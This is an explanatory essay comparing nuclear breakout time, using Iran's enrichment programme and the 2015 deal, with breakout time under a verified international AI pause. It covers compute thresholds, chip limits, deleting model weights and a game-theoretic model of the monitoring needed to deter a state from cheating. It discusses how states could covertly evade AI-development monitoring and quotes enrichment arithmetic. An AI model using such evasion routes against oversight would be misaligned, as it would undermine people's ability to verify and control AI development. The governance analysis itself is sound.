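# Breakout time in nuclear nonproliferation and in AI

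## What breakout time means for nuclear weapons

Breakout time is how long a state that already has the means would need to produce a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, once it decided to. People concerned with superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) have borrowed the measure because any agreement to limit AI development raises the same worry about how long the other states would have to respond if one quit or cheated. The measure got its present form in the long dispute over Iran's uranium programme, where its merits and faults are easiest to see.

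A state has nuclear latency when it has the materials, facilities and knowledge to build a bomb but has not built one. Japan, the usual example, has facilities for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimated that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month without inspectors noticing. Iran is also latent. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had the technical ability to build a bomb but had not made the political decision to build one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

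Breakout is the step from latency to a weapon. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, distinguishes a legal and a technical sense. In the legal sense, a state breaks out of its commitments under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. In the technical sense, it reaches weapons capability before diplomacy or force can prevent it. Covert breakout, or "sneakout", is breakout at sites the state has never declared to inspectors.

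In the Iran debate, breakout time ends when Iran has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and almost all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, which is roughly 90% in weapons-grade uranium. For "enough", most analysts use the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. This is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of U-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90%, though a bomb could need less. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the agency uses the figure to decide how often to inspect, and that halving it would mean inspecting about twice as often, which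 the agency can hardly afford.

Breakout time in this sense ends well before a state has a usable weapon. The enriched uranium comes out as a gas. Iran would still have to turn it into metal, shape the metal, build the explosive package around it and fit the result to a missile. The IAEA estimates that turning a uranium compound into finished metal parts takes one to three weeks, assuming that every facility exists and that the state has already built and tested all the other components. The Arms Control Association reports guesses that the whole process would take about a year (from former US officials) or about two years (from a leaked Israeli assessment). Breakout time also doesn't account for whether the state would decide to build a bomb.

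### Separative work

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so that the heavier U-238 molecules drift apart from the lighter U-235. Each pass splits the feed into a richer product and a poorer waste stream, the tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They give each kilogram of uranium a value V that depends on x, the fraction of U-235 in it, and count the work as the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

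V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

Work = P · V(p) + T · V(t) − F · V(f)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are their U-235 fractions. Breakout time is the work required divided by the work the centrifuges can do in a day.

Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, ran this calculation for a hypothetical secret site with 3,132 centrifuges, about as many as Iran originally designed its Fordow plant to hold. The site could do about 14,338 units of work a year, or 39.28 a day, with a mix of three advanced centrifuge models. The calculation assumes that Iran wants fuel for five bombs, the number it planned for in its weapons programme before 2004. Each bomb takes 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, in gas form, of which 16 kg remains in the finished core after losses, so the site has to make 100 kg.

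Suppose Iran starts from its 60% stock. The IAEA describes that material as enriched "up to" 60%, so Iran Watch cautiously treats it as 54%. Making 100 kg of product then takes 167 kg of feed and leaves 67 kg of tails at 0.3%. The product is worth 175.8 units, the tails 386.9 and the feed 2.1, which makes 560.5 units of work. At 39.28 a day that is a little over 14 days, and Iran Watch rounds up to 15. The same machines with poorer feed take far longer:

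| Starting material | Feed needed (kg) | Separative work (units) | Time (days) | Share of the work from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium | 167 | 560.5 | 15 | 3% |
| 5% uranium | 2,136 | 5,987 | 153 | 31% |
| Natural uranium | 22,425 | 19,464 | 496 | 100% |

Most of the work comes early because there is so much U-238 to remove at the start. More than 22 tonnes of natural uranium have to go through the machines, compared with 167 kg of the 60% material. A state that holds 5% uranium has already done more than two thirds of the work needed to reach the 90% used in a bomb. Arms control specialists therefore describe a stock of low-enriched uranium as stored enrichment work.

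The existing stock of uranium matters as much as the plant, and in this example much more. Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the breakout times, but starting with uranium enriched to 60% instead of natural uranium makes breakout about 35 times faster. To get the same gain by adding centrifuges, Iran would need more than 100,000 of them. The figures leave out the time to build the site and install the centrifuges. They also depend on how much uranium goes into a bomb. Using the IAEA's 25 kg of U-235 instead of Iran Watch's smaller amount increases every time in the table by about 40%.

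### The 2015 deal and the one-year target

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, used breakout time as a design target. In April 2015, the White House estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months and promised to extend it to at least a year for at least ten years.

The deal did this by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its enriched uranium. It allowed Iran to keep 6,104 centrifuges installed, all of the oldest model, the IR-1, and to use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. Before the talks ended, Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1s installed and about 10,000 running. Iran also agreed to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and to enrich no further than 3.67%. The centrifuge limits ran for ten years, and the limits on stock and enrichment level ran for fifteen.

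The one-year figure follows roughly from arithmetic. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written as the negotiations neared their end, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. An IR-1 centrifuge does at best about one unit a year, so 5,060 of them need about a year. This holds only if Iran has to start from close to natural uranium, which is why the deal also capped its stock of enriched uranium. With the 9,000 centrifuges then running, Heinonen calculated six to seven months from natural uranium and three months from Iran's existing low-enriched stock. Neither the centrifuge limit nor the stock cap would have been enough alone. Heinonen was also unsure that the deal would reach its one-year target, since the estimate for 6,500 centrifuges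 and 500 kg of stock was seven to eight months.

The argument for a one-year breakout time is that it leaves enough time to respond. Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* quotes Gary Samore, a former White House arms control coordinator, as saying that a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility". John Kerry, then secretary of state, spoke more loosely of having the opportunity to respond. Both remarks reflect the rule that breakout time must exceed the time it takes to detect the breach, decide what to do about it and carry out the response.

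The rule is older than the Iran talks. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement already made "timely detection" a goal, and the agency gave itself one month to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium and one year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran objected that a month was longer than a well-prepared state would need to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts, and still too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state.

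Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute estimates how long it would take to detect and act on an Iranian breach. If Iran made no effort to hide the breach, inspectors would notice within two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did hide it, confirmation would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, followed by at least another month of repeat samples and arguments with Iran. If detection takes three months, a breakout time of two to three months would give Iran the material for a weapon before anyone had confirmed the breach, while a breakout time of a year would leave nine months to decide and respond.

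Even nine months of breakout time may be too little, because governments are slow to decide how to respond. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, an article that the Bahraini institute Derasat reprinted, Heinonen and two co-authors warned that Washington would first have to validate its own intelligence through a bureaucratic process, and that a year might not be enough. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* pointed out that Iran could complete a breakout of four weeks or less before the deal's 30-day dispute procedure ended. It calculated that Iran could reach a breakout time that short without violating the deal. As the deal's limits expired, breakout time would fall to about ten weeks in year 13 and to under three weeks by year 16.

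Samore also gave a less flattering explanation of the one-year figure, saying the administration needed it "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". A February 2015 essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes the remark and argues that the number meant almost nothing. That goes too far, because the difference between three months and twelve matters on any reasonable estimate of detection time. But nobody seems to have derived the twelve-month figure from a careful estimate of how long a response would take.

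### Objections to the measure

Breakout estimates are usually worst cases. They suppose that every centrifuge runs continuously at its assumed output and that nobody sabotages anything. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) call their estimate a theoretical minimum and say the actual time would probably be longer. The minimum is the right figure for a government planning a response, because a response fast enough for the fastest breakout is also fast enough for a slower one.

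The estimates may not be minimums. FPRI noted that the one-year figure assumed Iran would expel the inspectors and then spend a year running only the centrifuges the deal had allowed it. But the surplus centrifuges would be in storage, and analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not think of a way to disable them that would take more than six months to reverse. Heinonen described a "creep-out", in which Iran could first keep low-enriched uranium it was due to ship abroad, blaming technical problems, and so start its breakout with more than the cap permitted.

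Secret sites are a more serious problem. Lincy and Milhollin point out that no country has ever openly diverted inspected material and raced to build a bomb, probably because doing so would invite an attack on the plant it depends on. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence judged that Iran would more likely use undeclared facilities. The headline breakout estimate therefore described the less likely route. Secret plants can also be small, since three thousand centrifuges fit into the area of two ice hockey rinks.

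Defenders of the deal replied that inspections are meant to address this problem, and that the JCPOA gave inspectors timely access to undeclared sites. The reply is fair, but it depends entirely on detection. Most of a hidden plant's breakout time may pass before anyone knows the plant exists, in which case it hardly matters whether the total was three months or twelve.

Even a plant everyone knows about can be hard to stop. FPRI argued that Iran would try a contested breakout at Fordow, deep inside a mountain, where extra months of warning would not help much if bombs could not reach the centrifuges. (The strikes of June 2025 did damage Fordow, so depth protected it less than the essay supposed.)

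Another objection to breakout time is that it counts only one bomb. A state with one untested bomb has to choose between testing it, which leaves nothing, and relying on a design that may fail. FPRI distinguishes "nominal" breakout time, for one significant quantity, from "effective" breakout time, for enough material to be reasonably sure of a deployable weapon. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal that FPRI attacked, makes the same complaint about the one-bomb count. The case for keeping the early end point is that one bomb's worth of material is about the last point at which outsiders can be fairly sure what is going on. Making the fissile material is the hardest step and the easiest to observe, whereas work on the other components can go on in small laboratories.

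The choice of end point can still change the answer greatly. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) put Iran's breakout time at zero because its 43 kg of 60% enriched uranium already contained slightly more than a significant quantity, and they reasoned that Iran could make a crude explosive from it without enriching further. In the same article, they estimated that Iran would need up to six months to test a device or deploy a crude one, and a year or two to put nuclear weapons on missiles.

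Finally, a precise breakout time can distract from how little anyone knows about a country's intent. Between mid-2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months, yet Iran announced its steps to the IAEA in advance, and the US State Department assessed that it was not working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association concludes that breakout time measures only capability, and worries that a countdown makes a bomb look inevitable and a military strike look necessary. There is still reason to want a long breakout time, since governments misread intentions and intentions change. Breakout estimates are more reliable for comparing two versions of a deal, where the same doubtful assumptions apply to both, than for forecasting what Iran will do.

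FPRI also argues that a long breakout time might weaken deterrence. If Iran expects other countries to spend a year deliberating and bargaining, it has less to fear from starting a breakout than if it expects an immediate strike. This could be right, but only where detection is quick, because a threat to strike immediately deters little if the fissile material is ready before anyone finds out.

### After 2018

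The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed its limits one after another. According to Lincy and Milhollin, Iran passed 3.67% enrichment in July 2019 and the 300 kg cap in August 2019, then reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. It also installed thousands of more powerful centrifuges. By May 2025 the plants at Natanz and Fordow could do about 130 units of enrichment work a day, and turning the 60% stock into enough material for one bomb took only 96 units. On those figures, Iran could have fuelled five bombs within about a week. Iran had also cut inspectors off from its centrifuge factories, so they no longer knew how many centrifuges it had.

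Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that over 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. The agency estimated that when the bombing started Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

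Nobody outside Iran has been able to check that stock since. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In mid-November, Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would stay out of the bombed sites until the war ended for good, as Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?* On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at the IAEA's board to let inspectors back, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, or whether the plant holds nuclear material, according to Reuters'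 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). No verified evidence shows that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb, but inspectors can't currently rule it out.

Breakout time can't be estimated reliably without inspectors. Iran Watch called prediction impossible after the 2025 strikes and offered scenarios instead. Breakout would take less than a month once a secret site is operating if Iran can recover most of its material and some of its centrifuges, or several years if it can recover little or nothing. The number of centrifuges is also uncertain. If Iran made 10% more advanced centrifuges than it installed between 2021 and 2025, it has over 1,300 spares somewhere. The 3,132-centrifuge site would need 15 days if Iran can get at 167 kg of the 440.9 kg of material it had in June 2025, and 496 days if it can't. The bombing probably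 lengthened Iran's breakout time, perhaps by a lot, but it also ended the inspections that would have shown by how much.

Detection time has also become harder to estimate. Heinonen's estimate of two weeks to notice an open breach assumed that inspectors regularly visited declared plants, and the estimate of three months for a hidden one assumed that they could go in and take samples. Inspectors can now do neither at the bombed sites, so a breach there would be discovered through foreign intelligence or an informer, and nobody can estimate how long that would take.

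## What would count as breakout in AI, and what compute thresholds measure

A breakout estimate for Iran has four parts: the uranium and centrifuges at the start, the amount of weapons-grade uranium at the end, the rate of enrichment in between, and the moment from which time is counted. An estimate for AI needs the same parts, but each is harder to determine. The starting point is the AI models, chips and research knowledge that an agreement allows a state to have. The end point is some dangerous capability. The speed depends on the chips, the methods and how much of the research existing models can do.

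People who regularly use the term "breakout time" don't always mean the same thing by it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a global halt to frontier AI development, has published two long documents that rely on the term. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define it in one place as how long an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity, such as making AI chips in secret, and in another as how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure it from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence until the group succeeds. A state could pass a permitted level within days and still be years from superintelligence, so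 a breakout time means little without a stated end point.

The start of an AI breakout is also hard to date. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a state that withdraws openly to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A state that cheats gives no notice, and its first steps may look like ordinary work. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, warns that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its effort to automate AI research. The draft treaty avoids arguments about intent by presuming that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. The first breach can therefore serve as the starting point, although the state may have decided to break out months earlier.

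### Why AI has no significant quantity

The IAEA could set a significant quantity because physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and choosing another reasonable amount changed the Iran estimate by only about 40%. AI has no similar quantity. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

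The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is the obvious end point for breakout, but it isn't very usable, because nobody could safely check whether a project had reached it.

Fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, comes earlier. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before that point because they think such systems could produce far superhuman AI within months or a few years. Reaching it is much like acquiring the first bomb's worth of uranium, since outsiders can say little with confidence about how long the remaining steps would take. But research becomes automated gradually. Barnett and Scher mention a fivefold speed-up of AI research as one possible test of whether a model is too dangerous to spread, though inspectors can't physically measure a speed-up as they can weigh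 uranium.

Another candidate for the end point of breakout is the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or another means of mass killing. Barnett and Scher point out that expert-level help of this kind may make terrorists more capable without changing much for states. It is therefore a poor end point for measuring a state's breakout, and autonomous research is the better one. An agreement that also has to guard against small groups needs both end points, and its breakout time is the time to whichever comes first.

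### Chips as centrifuges

Because capability is hard to measure, most proposals instead limit an input, such as training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sastry, Heim and colleagues compared compute with uranium in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, frontier AI needs advanced chips, and governments can monitor and restrict the supply chains for both. Drawing on that work, Barnett and Scher add that chips are easy to count and that large numbers of them are detectable.

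The supply of chips is in some ways easier to control than the supply of centrifuge parts. Several countries can supply centrifuge parts, but only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

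The comparison works better if chips stand for centrifuges rather than for uranium. Chips do the work, training compute is the amount of work, and the finished model corresponds to the enriched stock. The calculation then has the same form as the one for enrichment:

Training time = C / (N · r)

C is the compute the model needs, N is the number of chips, and r is the useful operations each chip does per second.

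This version also shows how the two cases differ. The separative work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium stays the same, whereas better methods keep lowering C. Inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium, but a model's weights are a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. Iran had only three enrichment plants known to be operating in 2025, while Brundage doubts that anyone could easily keep track of the top 100 data centres or models, let alone the top 1,000.

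### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies. MIRI's draft has several, and it counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's performance relative to Nvidia's H100.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
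| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training any model | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Holding connected chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites |

The 10^24 FLOP cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Scher and colleagues chose the cap because they expected models below it to be safe with the methods of the time, and because it left some room for better methods. They kept the main thresholds in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

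The chip limit is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite hard to find. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, notes that 16 is twice the number given as clearly safe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for stopping superintelligence.

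To see what the limits mean in time, suppose that a training run gets about 40% of an H100's peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A thousand chips then do 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 in 2.5 million seconds, which is 29 days. Sixteen chips need about five years. (Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume a faster, less precise number format and 50% use of the chips.)

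These times shrink if someone finds a way to train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year, halving in less than eight months.

| Compute needed for the same capability | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 5 years |
| Half as much | 14 days | 2.5 years |
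| After two years of threefold progress | 3 days | 6.6 months |
| After three years | 1 day | 2.2 months |

A fixed cap therefore gets looser every year. The 10^24 limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after three years to keep capability constant. After a little over four years, it would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft treaty requires no approval. The limit on unmonitored chips would become impractical even sooner, falling from 16 H100s to less than one in three years.

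The draft responds by banning research into better training methods and by letting officials lower the thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, before the treaty's council has to agree. A ban would probably slow the trend a good deal, but it would help less against a sudden jump. At least one such jump has already happened. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

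All these figures measure the time needed to reach a legal limit, which may be very different from the time needed to build something dangerous. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. If autonomous AI research required a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the same data centre would need 29 days. At 10^27 it would need 290 days, and at 10^28 about eight years. Nobody knows which of these is closest, or whether one large training run is the right thing to measure. If the end point is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the breakout time, a far larger error than the 40% in the Iran example.

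Limits on training new models also do not cover other routes to breakout. A state could take a strong existing model and train it further, which is called post-training. With 16 chips, it would reach the draft's limit on post-training in about six months, compared with five years for the limit on training new models. A state could also have existing models do research, which adds nothing to the count of training compute. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because it was not obvious in August 2025 that existing models were capable enough for it to matter much.

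That judgement has quickly become outdated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. AI research involves more than software, but a pause agreed today would still start from a much more dangerous point than MIRI had in mind when it drafted the treaty.

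### Working back from a target

The JCPOA's negotiators set a target for breakout time and chose limits to meet it. A September 2026 proposal would design an AI pause the same way. It defines a dangerous capability as fully autonomous AI research or the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons. The reasoning is that each new model helps researchers build the next one, so progress will be fastest just before a dangerous capability is reached. A harmless model could then be so close to a dangerous one that a cheat would get there before anyone noticed. The proposal would therefore set the permitted capability level based on how long it would take to get from that level to a dangerous one.

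The target is at least two to three years. The author wants to be confident that institutions will have at least one year to react, and would rather plan for three years and get one than plan for one and get four months. The one-year figure is somewhat arbitrary, as the author admits, and so was the JCPOA's.

Suppose the path to autonomous research has five equal stages, and research speed doubles after each one, so the stages take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. A state allowed to keep a model from the end of the fourth stage is one month from autonomous research. If it has to stop after the second stage, it is seven months away, and if it has to stop after the first, it is 15 months away.

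Negotiators can also adjust the number of chips. If research slows in proportion to the number of chips, then halving a state's chips turns the seven months into 14, which is almost as good as moving the permitted model back a whole stretch. According to the proposal, a pause with a stronger model and fewer chips could therefore have about the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and twice as many chips. Under the proposal, the authority running the pause would also change the limits as circumstances change. If a more efficient training method leaked, it could order the deletion of the best permitted models. If someone released the weights of a model above the permitted level, it could cut the number of chips that anyone may hold.

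According to the proposal, AI differs from enrichment in being nonlinear, since having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the other half. This is true of the quantity of uranium but not of its enrichment level. In Iran Watch's example, a state starting with 60% uranium had only 3% of the work left. In the invented AI example, a state that has finished four of the five stretches also has 3% of the time left. Negotiators with Iran already faced the problem that a permitted level can be harmless in itself but too close to a weapon, which is why the JCPOA capped enrichment at 3.67%.

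A capable AI model reduces the work left before breakout and also speeds up the research that remains. Uranium enriched to 60% also leaves less work to do, but it doesn't make the centrifuges run faster. Negotiators can use the enrichment formula to calculate exactly how much breakout time a lower cap would add, but nobody has a formula for how much a given model accelerates research.

The last stretch may not be the fastest, either. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that ideas get harder to find. If each stretch in the example required twice as much research as the one before, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed and all five would take equally long. There would still be reason to work back from a target, because a permitted level can be too close to danger even at constant speed. But how far back to set the level depends heavily on whether progress speeds up.

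The safety margin is also smaller than it looks. Planning for three years to be sure of one allows for a threefold error. A tenfold error, which the compute arithmetic gives no reason to rule out, would leave less than four months.

### Rolling back models and chips

The September proposal estimated that AI was only one to two years from full autonomous research at the current pace. On that forecast, freezing AI where it stood might well miss the target, so the proposal tentatively favored destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. But the forecast assumes research at full speed. A cheater with a fraction of today's chips would be slower, so a strict enough chip limit might reach the target without deleting any weights.

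Deleting models can't set AI back very far in any case, because anyone can download open-weight models. According to the proposal, the best of these are six to eight months behind the leading closed models, so destroying every closed model would move the starting point back by at most that much progress. Scher and colleagues don't think it's feasible to stop people from using open models already released, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them.

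It is also hard to confirm that a company has deleted a model. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that remained after Iran shipped some out, but a copy of a deleted model may survive on a drive somewhere. Barnett and Scher concede that verifying such a rollback looks difficult. Deleting a model also doesn't remove the smaller models that competitors have already trained on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

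Knowledge is harder still to remove. A team that has built a model knows that the approach works and which mistakes to avoid, so it would probably rebuild the model faster than it first built it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people and track where they work, as the draft treaty proposes, but that would only make it harder for them to use what they know.

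Chips are more promising, because destroying them has a lasting effect. Scher and colleagues think that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, and the effort would be conspicuous. They decided against decommissioning because they think inspectors can track chips well enough, and because the world would lose the chips' other uses. Their draft agreement would instead allow limits on annual chip production, so that no state could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

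The estimate of a decade assumes that training methods do not improve, and a rollback of chips is less effective if capable models survive it. Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited compute, and that countries might then have to delete those systems as well. Limits on chips can be the main means of keeping breakout time long only if the pause begins before such systems exist. After that, breakout time would depend on deletions that nobody yet knows how to verify.

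## How much warning a verified AI pause would leave

The breakout time that negotiators design into a pause may not last as long as the pause does. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how fast it could shrink. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, a leader and a follower, that have agreed to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. If the follower secretly carries on, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower passes it. (The leader could also try to sabotage the follower's project, but the model leaves that out.)

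The capability gap is the distance between the two countries' best AI on some scale of ability. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to close the gap if the leader stood still. A raw lead of six months could mean a catch-up time of about twelve months.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The follower's own research advances it by an amount a each month. It also learns what the leader has already worked out, and this diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month. The follower therefore advances by a + δG per month.

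Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed. Starting from a gap of G₀, what remains after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u compares what the follower gains by diffusion with what it gains by its own research at the moment the leader stops.

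Suppose the follower is six units behind and has been keeping pace with the leader at one unit a month, so the raw lead is six months. Diffusion accounts for 0.8 of each unit and the follower's own research for 0.2. Then δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, u is 4, and T* is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, but it slows as there is less left to copy, and by the end it is moving at only 0.2 units a month. If it had made all its progress through its own research, it would have caught up in six months.

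The twelve months are an assumption, however. Gan takes them, along with a raw lead of four to eight months, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The model calculates the share that would make both figures true, which is about 80% for a six-month lead, 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one.

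### Why the time runs down

In the full version of the model, research speeds up as AI improves, and each country's compute doubles every six months even during the pause. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a country's capacity for research doubles every year. A follower that honours the agreement for a year and then cheats has the same AI and the same gap to close as when the pause began, but its own research runs twice as fast. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two. The simple formula gives nearly the same results, with T* falling to 8.2 months when a doubles and 5.2 when a quadruples.

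A government that monitored only the size of its lead would notice nothing, because neither country's AI would have changed. The pause would resemble a version of the 2015 deal that capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% but let it install more centrifuges every year. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the follower began cheating at month 12, they would detect it more than a month after the follower had passed the leader.

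Catch-up time shrinks in the model only if the agreement lets chips accumulate. If compute stopped growing, catch-up time would also start above 12 months, because the 12-month figure assumes that the follower's compute keeps growing while it catches up. This is a strong argument for the limits on chip production that MIRI's draft treaty would permit. Protecting research secrets would help too. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months.

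### What the monitoring may cost

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Under the rule from the Iran talks, detection and response must be completed within the breakout time. Gan instead treats detection as a matter of chance and asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk.

The model gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and stays hidden until the window closes gets 3.2. If the other country catches it in time and restarts, both race and get 1.0. Compared with pausing, cheating gains a country 0.7 if it stays hidden and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. With a 12-month window, reaching that chance requires monitoring that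 would expose a cheat after 31 months on average. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to give the same chance.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by pausing instead of racing, which is 1.5 units. The baseline assumes no delay in restarting, so the window equals the catch-up time:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing |
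|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Gan calls 6.89 months the critical window, the length at which each country's monitoring cost equals its gain from the pause. Catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than the pause was worth.

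This deterrence is weak. A government that cheats anyway, because it misjudges the odds or values success more than the model assumes, succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, at a cost of 5.2 units against a gain of 1.5. On these numbers, it is worthwhile for the two countries to monitor enough to make cheating unattractive, but not enough to be confident of catching it.

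The last date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the baseline | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
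| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the model's 36-month pause holds for as long as cheating could succeed, which is until month 31.8. After that, a cheat would not have time to catch up before the pause ended.

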